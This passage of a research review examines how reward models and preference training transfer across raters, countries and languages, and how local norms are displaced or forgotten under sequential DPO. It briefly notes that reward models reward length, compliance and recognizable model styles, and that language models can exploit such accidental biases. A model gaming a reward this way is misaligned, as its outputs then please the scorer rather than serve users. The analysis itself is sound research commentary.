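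Studies that pool all of PRISM can test on far more raters. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) trained a reward model with 7 billion weights on 21,474 preference pairs from 1,113 participants and tested it on 278 others. It correctly predicted 64.0% of their choices, about 3 percentage points more than a model with half a billion weights. That accuracy is close to the best country-specific results, although the test sets differ. Nobody asked PRISM participants to judge the same pair twice, so it is unclear how much of the other 36% is due to their inconsistency rather than to errors a better model could avoid.

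Raj also found that some participants give high scores to almost everything on the 100-point scale, while others spread their scores more widely. Age, region, education, politics and English fluency did not significantly explain these habits. Gender did, but it accounted for less than 2% of the variation in participants' baseline scores. People from different groups may still prefer different responses, but a difference in average ratings between groups, like those Ali and colleagues found, can reflect individual scoring habits as well as taste.

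Accuracy can also fall on an unfamiliar group for reasons that have little to do with that group's preferences. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 reward models on different subsets of participants from PRISM and did the same for the English part of Community Alignment. For each pair of responses, they compared the predictions of models whose training set included the pair's rater with those of models whose training set did not.

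In the Community Alignment dataset, the models did much worse on unseen participants who had at most completed secondary school. This may not be a failure to generalize across social groups, because almost all of these participants came from a second round of recruitment, which the dataset's creators had added to reach less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these and other participants in English proficiency or in the subjects they discussed, and they consider the recruitment round the most significant difference. Education and recruitment round overlap too closely in this dataset to tell which one explains the models' worse performance.

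Good accuracy on unseen people can also be misleading. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of a reward model's success was which language model had written each response. Some of the 21 language models were more popular than others, and the reward models learned to recognize their styles. The reward models also tended to favour longer and more compliant responses. These shortcuts transfer well because they work for most people in most countries, but they reflect little about anyone's values. The reward models did less well on politically charged subjects, where the right prediction depends on the asker's stance. Tests of existing reward models show related weaknesses, which matter when auditing for displacement.

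In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested transfer from one dataset to another. They trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of the five countries in the Community Alignment dataset, using data from that country's participants. During training, a second language model supplied explanations of why someone with a given background might have chosen one response over another, drawing on theories of personality, culture, values, morality and beliefs about the world. The trained model writes its own explanation before it predicts a choice.

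The researchers then used these models to predict the choices of PRISM participants from the same countries. The Brazilian model was right 68.7% of the time and the Indian one 64.2%, compared with 63.5% and 59.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the same demographic details. The models' training therefore carried over to different people, prompts and responses.

The result may not reflect anything specific to Brazil or India, though. The main results don't include the Brazilian model's performance on Indian participants or a comparison with a model trained on all five countries. The tests may also involve few people, because neither country is among those Oh and colleagues selected for having more than 20 PRISM participants. Dey and colleagues translated all their training data into English to keep language out of the comparison, so the result doesn't address what changes when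 people write in Portuguese or Hindi.

### The missing comparison

The experiment that would settle most of these doubts is easy to describe. Train a model on each group, then test every model on unseen raters from every group. With made-up numbers, the result might look like this:

| Model | Accuracy on unseen raters from A | Accuracy on unseen raters from B |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 58% | 58% |
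| Further trained on A | 64% | 62% |
| Further trained on B | 61% | 65% |

Training on A raised accuracy for B by 4 points through transfer. Training on B's own data raised it by 7, so 3 points depended on having judgments from B. A researcher who trained and tested only on B would see the 7-point gain and could mistake all of it for B's distinctive taste. The comparison needs equal amounts of data from each group, and a second model trained on different people from A to show how much results vary by chance. Repeating the comparison on the disagreement set would show whether the gain for B came with a loss of B's own norms.

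No study appears to have published a full table of this kind for social groups. Community Alignment would be a good dataset for making one, because people in several countries judged the same responses.

Until then, the best estimate of how much transfers comes from comparing general and country-specific training. The small general model in the study by Oh and colleagues scored 8.6 points above guessing before it was trained on a country's data and 12.1 points above afterwards. General training therefore accounted for about 70% of the fine-tuned model's advantage over guessing. For Tülu 3, the share was about 98%. National taste explains at most the remainder, because some of it could come from adjustment to PRISM's prompts and models, which the model could have learned equally well from any country's participants.

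These shares are averages across all choices, and most choices in PRISM depend on qualities such as whether a response answers the question. The 70% and 98% figures therefore don't measure how much groups agree on what matters to them.

Shared taste is thus a good explanation for why country-specific training adds so little to a strong general model, but a weaker one for the small gaps between the models that Ali and colleagues trained. With so much disagreement inside each group and so few ratings, those models were unlikely to learn a distinctive norm, and a single AI judge was unlikely to detect one. The true differences could be larger than the measured 0.035 to 0.049, or the measured differences could be partly an accident of who took part.

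## Transfer between languages and countries: what carries over and what is lost

Human judgments are expensive to collect, and developers have few of them in most languages. The country-specific reward models built from PRISM don't solve this problem, because the PRISM conversations are in English. Developers would therefore like to know whether preferences learned in one language also hold for people who write in another. Experiments from 2024 suggested that preferences transfer very well between languages, but some of those experiments could not have detected the loss of a local norm.

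### Reusing a reward model in another language

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models in one language and used them to improve a language model's responses in another. They had human ratings of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and ranked replies from open-ended conversations in English, Spanish and Russian. They used the reward models for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Judges compared the results with responses from the same language model without either method, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

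The six summarization languages form 30 pairs of different source and target languages. Across these pairs, best-of-n selection with the source-language reward model won 58.8% of comparisons, as judged by a large Google model. In the best cases, human judges who described themselves as native or advanced speakers preferred the improved responses more than 70% of the time. Translating the ratings data into the target language and training a new reward model on it worked slightly less well, winning 57.5% of comparisons.

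A reward model trained in another language sometimes even beat one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that this happens because reward models learn accidental biases. A Spanish reward model might score answers higher for using certain Spanish words, and a Spanish language model can exploit this by using them often. It would rarely produce the English words that raise an English reward model's scores. Their own check supports this explanation only slightly, since word counts explained 65% of the variation in reward models' scores in the language they were trained in and 63% in other languages.

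Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) reported a more consistent advantage for English in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They combined 86,000 preference pairs from five English datasets and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a separate reward model on each version, starting from two models with 3 billion weights, and tested the reward models on a translation of RewardBench, a standard English set of response pairs. The table shows how often the reward models scored the preferred response higher.

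| Test language | Llama, trained on translated pairs | Llama, trained on English pairs | Qwen, trained on translated pairs | Qwen, trained on English pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |

The English reward models scored highest in every row of the table. Language models trained with DPO on labels from the English reward models also did as well as or better than those trained on labels from the target-language reward models. Hong and colleagues attribute this to English training disturbing the base model's internal representations less than training in other languages does.

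Much of the advantage came from programming and mathematics, where correctness doesn't depend on the language. In Chinese, the English-trained Llama model gained 26.7 points on these reasoning tasks but lost 14.0 points on ordinary chat. Without the reasoning tasks, it would have averaged 67.1%, compared with 69.9% for the model trained on Chinese translations. Tastes can differ most in chat, though the quality of the translations may also have contributed to the drop.

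### What a translated test cannot detect

The Korean reward model in this experiment did not learn from any Korean judgments. Every version of the training and test data used the labels from the original English datasets. The experiment therefore shows that English text works well for teaching one particular set of preferences, but not whether Koreans have those preferences.

Suppose an English test pair contrasts a blunt and a deferential refusal of the uncle's request, and the original annotators preferred the blunt one. After translation into the language of group B, the blunt refusal still counts as correct, so a model that has kept B's norm of deference gets the item wrong. If groups A and B disagree on 20% of the pairs, a model that always follows A scores 100% on the translated test, although people in B would agree with it only 80% of the time. A model that always follows B scores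 only 80%.

This problem affects the study by Wu and colleagues less, because people rated summaries in each language and speakers of the target language judged some of the results. But what makes a good summary probably varies little between languages. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a good English response may not be good in translation when the task depends more on culture.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jinnai varied the language of the training text separately from the moral norms it reflected. A model trained on English text reflecting Japanese norms matched Japanese commonsense morality better than one trained on Japanese text reflecting Western norms. For that task, the norms in the data mattered more than the language.

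Translation can also change what a test item measures. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) gave ten open models 362 English items, each with a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation, and measured which continuation each model gave a higher probability. Kumar then translated the items into seven languages, and in all seven, every model leaned less towards the stereotypes on average than in English. An auditor could easily conclude that the models were less biased in those languages.

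On individual items, a model's score in English only weakly predicted its score on the translation, with a correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.48 when Kumar reworded the item in English. Scores within a language could be quite stable, since rewording an item in Hindi gave a correlation of 0.84. The models may therefore have had different leanings in Hindi rather than weaker ones, and either would be consistent with the average.

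Kumar also discarded 37 translations because the two continuations had become identical, mostly in languages that don't mark gender on the pronoun. These were stereotype items, but a preference pair could lose its contrast in the same way. If translation software gave the blunt and the deferential refusal the same level of formality, the pair would no longer test the norm.

### Prompts and ratings from native speakers

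For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write roughly 900 harmful prompts per language. The writers labelled a prompt "global" if people anywhere would recognize the harm, and "local" if recognizing it takes knowledge of a particular culture or history. One local prompt in Filipino asks why the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, should not receive an education.

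The researchers then trained a model with 8 billion weights in six of the languages, using a mix of ordinary prompts and harmful prompts based on the earlier ones. They trained three versions, in which the harmful prompts were only global, only local, or both. The table shows how often the models gave harmful responses after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The starting model's figures are calculated from the relative reductions the researchers report.

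| Harmful prompts in the training data | Harmful responses to local prompts | Harmful responses to global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | about 26% | about 36% |
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on global prompts also helped with local ones, and training on local prompts reduced global harm more than training on global prompts did. The second result is partly specific to DPO, because after supervised fine-tuning alone the rates of global harm were much closer, at 11.0% with local prompts and 12.7% with global ones.

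French was an exception to the general improvement. Harmful responses to French prompts fell by about a third overall but increased for the local prompts. Aakanksha and colleagues have no explanation for this.

Local harms in this dataset are ones that outsiders might not notice but might still disapprove of once they understood them. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether a shared aversion to harm extends to unfamiliar cases. It provides less evidence about what happens when two groups want opposite responses.

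Native speakers supplied the prompts, but GPT-4 supplied the preferences by choosing the better response in each training pair. GPT-4 also scored the results. When native speakers checked a sample, they judged 30.5% of the DPO model's responses harmful, while GPT-4's figure was 14.4%. Both sets of judgments showed a large improvement over the starting model, but GPT-4 missed much of what native speakers objected to.

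Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, collected preferences directly from native speakers, who rated 31,700 responses from 1 to 10 for how well they fit the culture's expectations. The responses answered 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese about matters such as social norms, proverbs and everyday customs. The researchers trained models with DPO on the best- and worst-rated responses to each question, and compared them with models trained with DPO on general preference data. GPT-4o scored the trained models' answers to 150 held-out questions per culture against a human reference answer. The table gives the average scores for Chinese.

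| Preference data | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.49 | 7.29 | 3.78 | 3.53 |
| UltraFeedback, translated from English | 6.38 | 7.55 | 4.16 | 3.31 |
| OpenOrca, translated from English | 6.26 | 7.43 | 3.26 | 3.48 |
| HelpSteer3, human judgments in Chinese on general subjects | 6.13 | 7.00 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| CARE | 6.90 | 7.61 | 4.89 | 3.61 |

Translated data made two of the four models slightly worse at Chinese questions, which fits the idea that English preferences can displace local ones. That explanation is less certain because HelpSteer3, whose judgments did not come from translation, also lowered the scores of three models. CARE's advantage therefore seems to depend on its subject matter as well as on who did the rating, because a general dataset contains few pairs in which the better answer depends on a cultural norm. For Llama in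 Arabic, however, translated UltraFeedback did as well as CARE.

Guo and colleagues also varied which culture the training questions were about, keeping the number of pairs equal. Training Llama only on questions about foreign cultures lowered its scores on the local one. Including local questions raised them, from 4.69 to 4.87 for Chinese culture and from 2.98 to 3.50 for Arab culture, and an even mix of local and foreign questions did best. But Chinese speakers rated the Chinese-language responses in every condition, including those about Germany or the United States. The experiment therefore shows that training on questions about other cultures can complement training on local ones, but it doesn't show that training on foreign raters' preferences would also help.

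The raters agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.92, far above that of the toxicity ratings in the study by Ali and colleagues. People may agree much more about what their culture expects than about what they personally find offensive. But only two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese speakers supplied most of the ratings, with nine more checking a sample, so the dataset contains little information about variation within each culture.

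Part of what looks like a failure to follow local preferences is a lack of knowledge, and a few hundred comparisons can't teach a model to respect a custom it doesn't know. Further training on Japanese text, before any preference data, raised Llama's score on the Japanese questions from 2.63 to 5.69. DPO on CARE then added only 0.32.

### How tuning changed models for different countries

In the experiments described so far, researchers transferred preferences deliberately. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) instead studied how people in other countries fared when developers tuned models mainly for English-speaking users. They compared nine models, all descended from Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B, at successive stages of training.

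One study compared dialects of English using transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The models had to guess the word from conversations between American, Indian or Nigerian speakers. Before tuning, they did almost equally badly on all three dialects, with accuracy of about 5% for Llama and 8% for Mistral. Supervised fine-tuning of one Mistral model raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1% to as much as 17.1%.

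In the terms used here, this was transfer rather than interference, since the model improved for Indian and Nigerian speakers too. They gained less than Americans did, so a developer could judge the training a success by looking only at their scores before and after, or a failure by looking only at the gap with Americans.

The models also improved in many other languages, although their developers had set out to make English assistants. On a multiple-choice reading test, most languages improved significantly and none got significantly worse. On a second test, which asked models to find an answer in a passage, one model line whose fine-tuning data was 99.9% English got significantly worse in six of nine languages. Another model, Tülu, improved in most languages, and about 13% of its supposedly English data was in other languages. English still gained the most from Tülu's training on the reading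 test, so this small multilingual share did not cause the "curse of multilinguality", in which adding languages lowers performance in each one. Bengali, which had only 71 examples in Tülu's data, got worse on the passage test in every model. Some of the apparent transfer from English therefore came from accidental training on the other languages.

Opinions changed differently. Ryan and colleagues measured how closely each model's answers matched those of people in seven countries, using 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in all seven had answered. The table shows how much closer Llama 2's answers were to those from the United States than to those from three other countries. A negative figure means they were closer to the other country's.

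| Compared with | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | +0.3 points | +4.5 points |
| China | +1.4 points | +3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | +3.5 points |

The other models followed a similar pattern, and all of them went from agreeing more with Nigerians to agreeing more with Americans. The balance between the United States and Germany or Australia did not change significantly. Each figure is the difference between two similarity scores, so it doesn't show by itself whether agreement with Nigerians fell or rose more slowly than agreement with Americans. Either way, people in some countries got a model whose opinions were more distinctly American than its base model's.

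A reward model's bias does not always carry over to the language model trained with it. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 Reddit questions that ask for opinions about countries, such as which has the best flag. They filled in 181 countries as answers and used the reward model behind the chatbot Starling to score them. On average, it rated 99.4% of the other countries below the United States, and its ranking closely matched how favourably Americans viewed countries in Gallup polls. The chatbot, however, ranked countries much as its base model did. According to the researchers, preference training probably contained few questions like these, so the reward model's bias had little chance to affect the chatbot. Auditing only the reward model can therefore overstate how much the language model will learn from it.

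### Audits from 2026

The models in that study were small and are now old. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten personal dilemmas, including arranged marriage, an elder child's wish to move abroad, and whether to challenge a manager. Each prompt indicated that the user came from one of ten countries, either by its language, by a sentence such as "I am from India", or by both. Two other language models scored the 840 responses from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist).

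The models' advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than answers to related World Values Survey questions in the same countries. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, and was 0.82 for India. Among topics, the gap was widest for women's careers after marriage and for arranged marriage. On challenging a manager, the models' advice was slightly more deferential than the survey answers.

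Japan was the only country where the advice was more collectivist than the survey answers, by 0.43 points. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to an outdated stereotype of Japan in the training data. But Japan also had the most individualist survey answers of the ten countries. A model that gave everyone similar, moderately individualist advice would appear too individualist for Nigeria and too collectivist for Japan, even if it had learned no stereotype of either.

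The models also responded differently to the prompt's language. When the prompt stated the user's country, writing it in the local language instead of English made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist. The difference was not statistically significant for GPT-5.4. The stated country affected all three models' advice more than the language did. Someone who writes in Hindi without mentioning India may therefore get advice that fits India less well than someone who writes in English and mentions it.

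The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because judges' scores for advice and national survey averages have no natural common unit, and the two judges' scores correlated only moderately (0.58). The audit compares finished models with surveys, so it doesn't show whether preference training displaced collectivist advice or the base models never favoured it.

Czolgowski and Iyasele did compare models before and after training, though on a narrower question. They asked three open models to answer one survey question, "How important is God in your life?", as members of 63 demographic groups in China, Slovakia and the United States, and compared the answers with those of real people. The Chinese model Qwen3-4B matched Chinese respondents worst, so a model doesn't necessarily match people in the country where it was built.

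Czolgowski and Iyasele then fine-tuned a Polish model, Bielik, on other survey answers from the five groups it had matched worst. Its mismatch with the surveys fell by 16.8%, and all five groups benefited. But those five had been mostly older Americans, and after the training the five worst-matched groups were older Chinese people. They conclude that the training redistributed the bias instead of removing it. The new ranking alone doesn't prove that the model matched the Chinese groups worse than before, since the original five may simply have overtaken them. It does show why developers should check the groups that a correction did not target.

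### Universal and local questions

Some questions should get the same answer in every language, and others should not. The share of water in the human body doesn't depend on who asks, but the emergency telephone number does. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, used this difference to measure transfer and loss together. They took the 12-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 and applied four methods that make a model treat different languages more alike. For each, they recorded two changes in accuracy, averaged over Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic:

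transfer = accuracy on universal questions after − accuracy before

localization = accuracy on local questions after − accuracy before

The universal questions came from a multilingual test of academic knowledge. The local ones came from a test of everyday culture, with phrases such as "in Greece" removed so that the model had to infer the country from the language. Han and colleagues plot the change in performance on one set against the change on the other, and call this the transfer-localization plane. An ideal method would improve performance on both sets.

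All four methods improved the average on universal questions, by between 0.3 and 2.3 percentage points, but lowered it on local questions. Cross-lingual optimization had the largest local loss, at 3.4 points, and gained 1.9 points on universal questions.

That method is a variant of DPO in which each pair contains a Korean response and its English counterpart, and the preferred one is in the language of the prompt. The pairs are meant to teach the model only which language to answer in. However, the Korean responses are machine translations of answers to English prompts, so the model may also learn to give a Korean speaker an English speaker's answer. The translated data can't fully explain the loss, because simple fine-tuning on the same translations caused the smallest loss.

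About 40% of the local questions had an answer option that was correct for the United States or Britain. As training progressed, the models chose this option more often when answering in other languages. A Korean speaker, for example, would increasingly get an American or British answer in place of the correct Korean one, which is close to displacement as defined here.

Han and colleagues next asked whether the local knowledge was still in the model. They used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs and leaves its weights alone:

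h′ = h + γ · v

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is a direction, and γ sets how far to push h along v. The direction for local answers is the average difference in activations between questions with and without the country's name. A second direction, from questions in English and in other languages, pushes the model towards its English representations and helps with universal questions.

The two directions worked best at different layers of the 48-layer model, layer 20 for universal questions and layer 28 for local ones. At layer 28 the directions were nearly perpendicular, so pushing along one hardly affected the other. In a model that had already undergone simple fine-tuning, pushing towards local answers at the middle layer alone raised accuracy on local questions from 46.9% to 48.1% and lowered accuracy on universal ones by 0.1 points. Applying each direction at its best layer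 gave a better balance than applying either alone, and also helped models trained with the stronger methods.

So some of the local knowledge had survived and was only harder to reach. Steering recovered less in the models with the strongest cross-lingual training, and it never brought their preference for American and British answers back to the original model's level. Han and colleagues conclude that some cultural nuance is lost for good, but their experiment shows only that this kind of steering did not recover it. A different intervention or renewed training might recover it.

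The study also measures knowledge more than preference, since giving the wrong emergency number for a country is a factual error in a way that a blunt refusal is not. The result still bears on norms, because a model that ignores the user's language when choosing an emergency number may also ignore it when choosing how politely to refuse. But language is only a rough clue to country. For Spanish, the researchers counted the answers from Spain as correct, so a model that gave a Mexican user the Mexican answer would have lost points.

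### Borrowing examples from neighbouring cultures

Countries with a common language or history might be able to share preference data, which would help those that have little of their own. Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* with about 3,200 questions on daily life in 13 Arab countries. They gave a model 12 examples from one country and measured its accuracy across the region. In one version, they put the examples in the prompt. In another, called DITTO, they repeatedly trained the model with a form of DPO, using the examples as the preferred responses.

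The table shows the average change in accuracy on multiple-choice questions, in percentage points. The first two models are multilingual, and the other two specialize in Arabic.

| Model | Accuracy without examples | Change with DITTO | Change with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 34.6% | +22.8 | +3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.7% | +17.6 | +17.7 |
| ALLaM 7B | 69.9% | +0.1 | −14.9 |
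| SILMA 9B | 70.8% | +1.1 | +0.5 |

The multilingual models' gains may not reflect strong transfer between Arab countries. Gemma started out barely better than guessing on the three-option questions, so 12 examples may have taught it more about how to answer this kind of question than about Arab culture. That would also explain why the Arabic models, which already did well, gained almost nothing from DITTO, and why examples from Indonesia or the United States helped as much as Arab ones, or more, in some multiple-choice tests. When the models had to judge complete sentences instead of choosing a lettered option, the average gains were at most 3.5 points.

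Gains also varied with the country the examples came from. With DITTO, examples from Jordan raised Gemma's accuracy by 33.9 points, while examples from Yemen raised it by only 5.7. With just 12 examples per country, this gap could reflect which examples the researchers happened to pick as much as any difference between Jordan and Yemen.

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate adapter on each of ten cultures' answers to the World Values Survey, then tested every adapter on recognizing offensive language in every culture. Preference studies still lack a full grid of this kind. If the adapters had captured something distinctive about each culture, each should do best on its own culture's texts. For example, the Korean adapter should do best on Korean texts.

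The measure divides the score of a culture's own adapter by the best score any adapter achieves on that culture, then averages the results across cultures. If the Korean adapter scored 30 on Korean texts and the best of the ten adapters scored 40, Korea's value would be 0.75. An average of 1 would mean that every culture's own adapter worked best for it. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.76, Gemma 2 9B 0.81 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.92, so another culture's adapter often worked better.

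Adilazuarda and colleagues call this cultural interference, but the adapters were separate, so training on Turkish answers could not have damaged the Korean adapter. It is more likely that the survey answers contained little that helps with offensive language and that the training mostly taught the models to follow instructions. Llama's share of unusable answers fell from 21% to 11%. Adding descriptions of how people in each culture behave in particular situations raised Llama's average from 0.76 to 0.89, but made much less difference for Gemma and Qwen. Adding Wikipedia articles as well returned Llama's average to 0.76. Testing whether a culture's norms transfer therefore requires data that contains those norms in a usable form.

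People's judgments suggest that the values of even closely neighbouring countries are not interchangeable. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, the first three of which share a Confucian heritage. Estimates of one culture's values shifted when the researchers substituted judgments from another culture, and also when they kept only some demographic subgroups of the same culture. A developer who surveys people in the right country can therefore still misjudge its values if the sample is too narrow.

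## Training on a second group after the first: what survives

Developers often collect preference data in rounds. They might train a model on group B's judgments, then fine-tune it on group A's a year later. Neural networks often become much worse at one task after learning a second, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Sequential training makes forgetting more likely because the second stage's loss doesn't penalize the model for losing what it learned in the first. When developers pool both groups' data, B's loss is part of the training loss, so later updates can correct one that harms B. If the second stage uses only A's data, B's loss can keep rising without affecting the training loss.

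The KL penalty doesn't fill this gap because it penalizes movement away from the first-stage model only on prompts from the new data. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves an upper limit on forgetting that depends on the KL divergence measured on the earlier task's data. A penalty on the new prompts can therefore prevent forgetting only if they are similar enough to the old ones.

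### Two rounds of DPO

Later training doesn't always harm what a model learned earlier. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train a low-rank adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one objective and then on another. They did this for four pairs of objectives, in both orders, and scored each test pair of responses by its reward margin, the quantity inside the sigmoid in the DPO loss. The margin is positive if training has strengthened the model's preference for the better response. DPO's reference model changes between stages, but the researchers always computed these margins against the original Llama model, so scores from different stages are comparable. Accuracy is the share of test pairs with a positive margin, and 50% means no change from the base model.

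| Dataset | First objective, then second | Margin on first objective, before and after second stage | Accuracy on first objective, before and after second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HH | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
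| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, then honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction following | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

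On HH, training on harmlessness after helpfulness cut the helpfulness margin by 68.8%, while the reverse order cut the harmlessness margin by 23.6%. In PKU-SafeRLHF, many harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer. This gave a harmlessness margin about 15 times as large as in HH, and helpfulness training did not reduce it. On UltraFeedback, the objectives helped each other. Training on instruction following alone raised the honesty margin from 0 to 7.5.

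Harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin by 0.503 in the model that had already learned helpfulness and by 0.508 in the one that had not. These similar drops suggest a trade-off in which this harmlessness data reduces helpfulness in any model. The 68.8% figure is therefore weak evidence that the model forgot most of what it had learned about helpfulness, or that recently learned preferences are fragile.

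The order of training also had little effect on the final result on HH, where harmlessness had the larger margin either way. The model that learned harmlessness first ended with margins of 0.71 for harmlessness and 0.28 for helpfulness, and the model that learned helpfulness first ended with 0.61 and 0.23. Each order was run only once, so the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

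### What the averages hid

Bhandari and colleagues also tracked individual test pairs, measuring how much more probability the model assigned to the preferred response than to the rejected one, averaged over the words of each response. When the model was trained on harmlessness after helpfulness on HH, this gap still widened for 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs. It shrank most for the quarter of pairs on which the model had been most confident and hardly changed for the least confident quarter. On UltraFeedback, the gap grew most for the most confident quarter.

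Sometimes the average moved in one direction and most pairs moved in the other. When training on verbosity followed training on coherence, the average gap on coherence pairs grew very slightly, but the gap grew for only 43.1% of those pairs. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the helpfulness margin doubled after harmlessness training while accuracy fell by 10 points. This can happen when large gains on some pairs outweigh losses on many others.

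Bhandari and colleagues compared the two objectives' gradients during the second stage and found them almost perpendicular, with a mean cosine between −0.007 and +0.028 in all eight runs. The adapter also moved at right angles to its first-stage direction instead of back along it. They conclude that directly opposed gradients are probably not the main cause of the losses, although the gradient rule would predict that they are. They suggest instead that the new data's different prompts may make the model drift, that one objective may give a stronger signal, that internal representations may change indirectly, or that the model may suffer from no longer seeing the earlier data.

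Their measurements are fairly weak evidence against the gradients opposing each other, though. They cover only the adapter's weights, one fixed batch of earlier examples and five to eight moments per run. Gradients from small batches are noisy, which pulls the cosine towards zero, and the effect of a slightly negative cosine can add up over hundreds of steps. On UltraFeedback the cosines were just as close to zero, yet the second stage raised the first objective's margin by about 7 or 8 points, depending on the training order. If the cosine didn't reflect such a large benefit, it might not reflect the harm on HH either.

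### From objectives to groups

The two HH datasets represent objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than groups of people. Bhandari and colleagues found no pairs with opposite labels in them, and less than 1% of the prompts appeared in both. Groups A and B, however, can disagree about the same pair, in which case their gradients on it are exactly opposed. Training on A could then push B's margin on the disagreement set below zero, as when Liu and colleagues reversed a model's political leaning. Signal strength probably matters for groups too. If B's judgments contrast very different responses and A's contrast similar ones, B's norm should be harder to displace.

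*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that training data causes the most forgetting when it contradicts what the model has already learned. It attributes most forgetting in supervised fine-tuning to "confident conflicts", words in the training data that the model finds improbable because it confidently predicts something else. Leaving these words out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) similarly links the loss of safety training to the examples that diverge most from the model's predictions.

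If a model has learned from B to open every refusal with thanks, A's blunt openings are all confident conflicts. Leaving them out of training would protect B's norm, but only by preventing the model from learning A's. For this reason, *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, treats alignment to changing values as a problem of arbitration as well as retention. Someone has to decide which values the model should keep, update, or apply only in certain contexts.

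### How far the model moves from its start

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from its starting point, whatever the training method. They measure this distance on prompts from the new task as KL(π_0 ‖ π), where π_0 is the model before training on that task and π is the model afterwards.

Researchers trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Models trained with reinforcement learning (GRPO without a KL penalty) kept much more of their earlier ability than models that reached the same accuracy through supervised fine-tuning. Across both methods, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. The size of the weight changes explained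 at most 58% in the image experiment.

Reinforcement learning changes the model less because it learns from the model's own outputs. Suppose 30% of a model's refusals are clear and deferential, 10% are clear and blunt, and 60% are muddled, and the reward depends only on clarity. Reinforcement learning makes both kinds of clear refusal more common in proportion to how common they already are, so the model ends up writing 75% deferential and 25% blunt refusals. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, the resulting policy is the closest to the starting one of all policies that earn the full reward.

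Supervised fine-tuning on clear messages from group A would instead make every message blunt. The divergence KL(π ‖ π_0) is log(1 / 0.4) ≈ 0.92 for the first policy and log(1 / 0.1) ≈ 2.30 for the second. The proof uses this direction of KL, which predicted forgetting almost as well as the other direction. Both policies produce only clear messages, but only supervised fine-tuning has displaced B's norm.

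To check this explanation, the researchers compared four algorithms on the science questions. The two that trained the model on its own answers caused less forgetting than the two that used fixed answers, and using wrong answers as negative examples made little difference. DPO also uses fixed pairs, so it may cause more forgetting too, although the study tested a related method, SimPO. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. It caused less in the image experiment when the researchers chose, from the possible correct labels, the ones that kept the model closest to its starting point.

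This protection covers only behavior that doesn't affect the reward. If A's judgments produce a reward for bluntness, reinforcement learning will make refusals blunt too.

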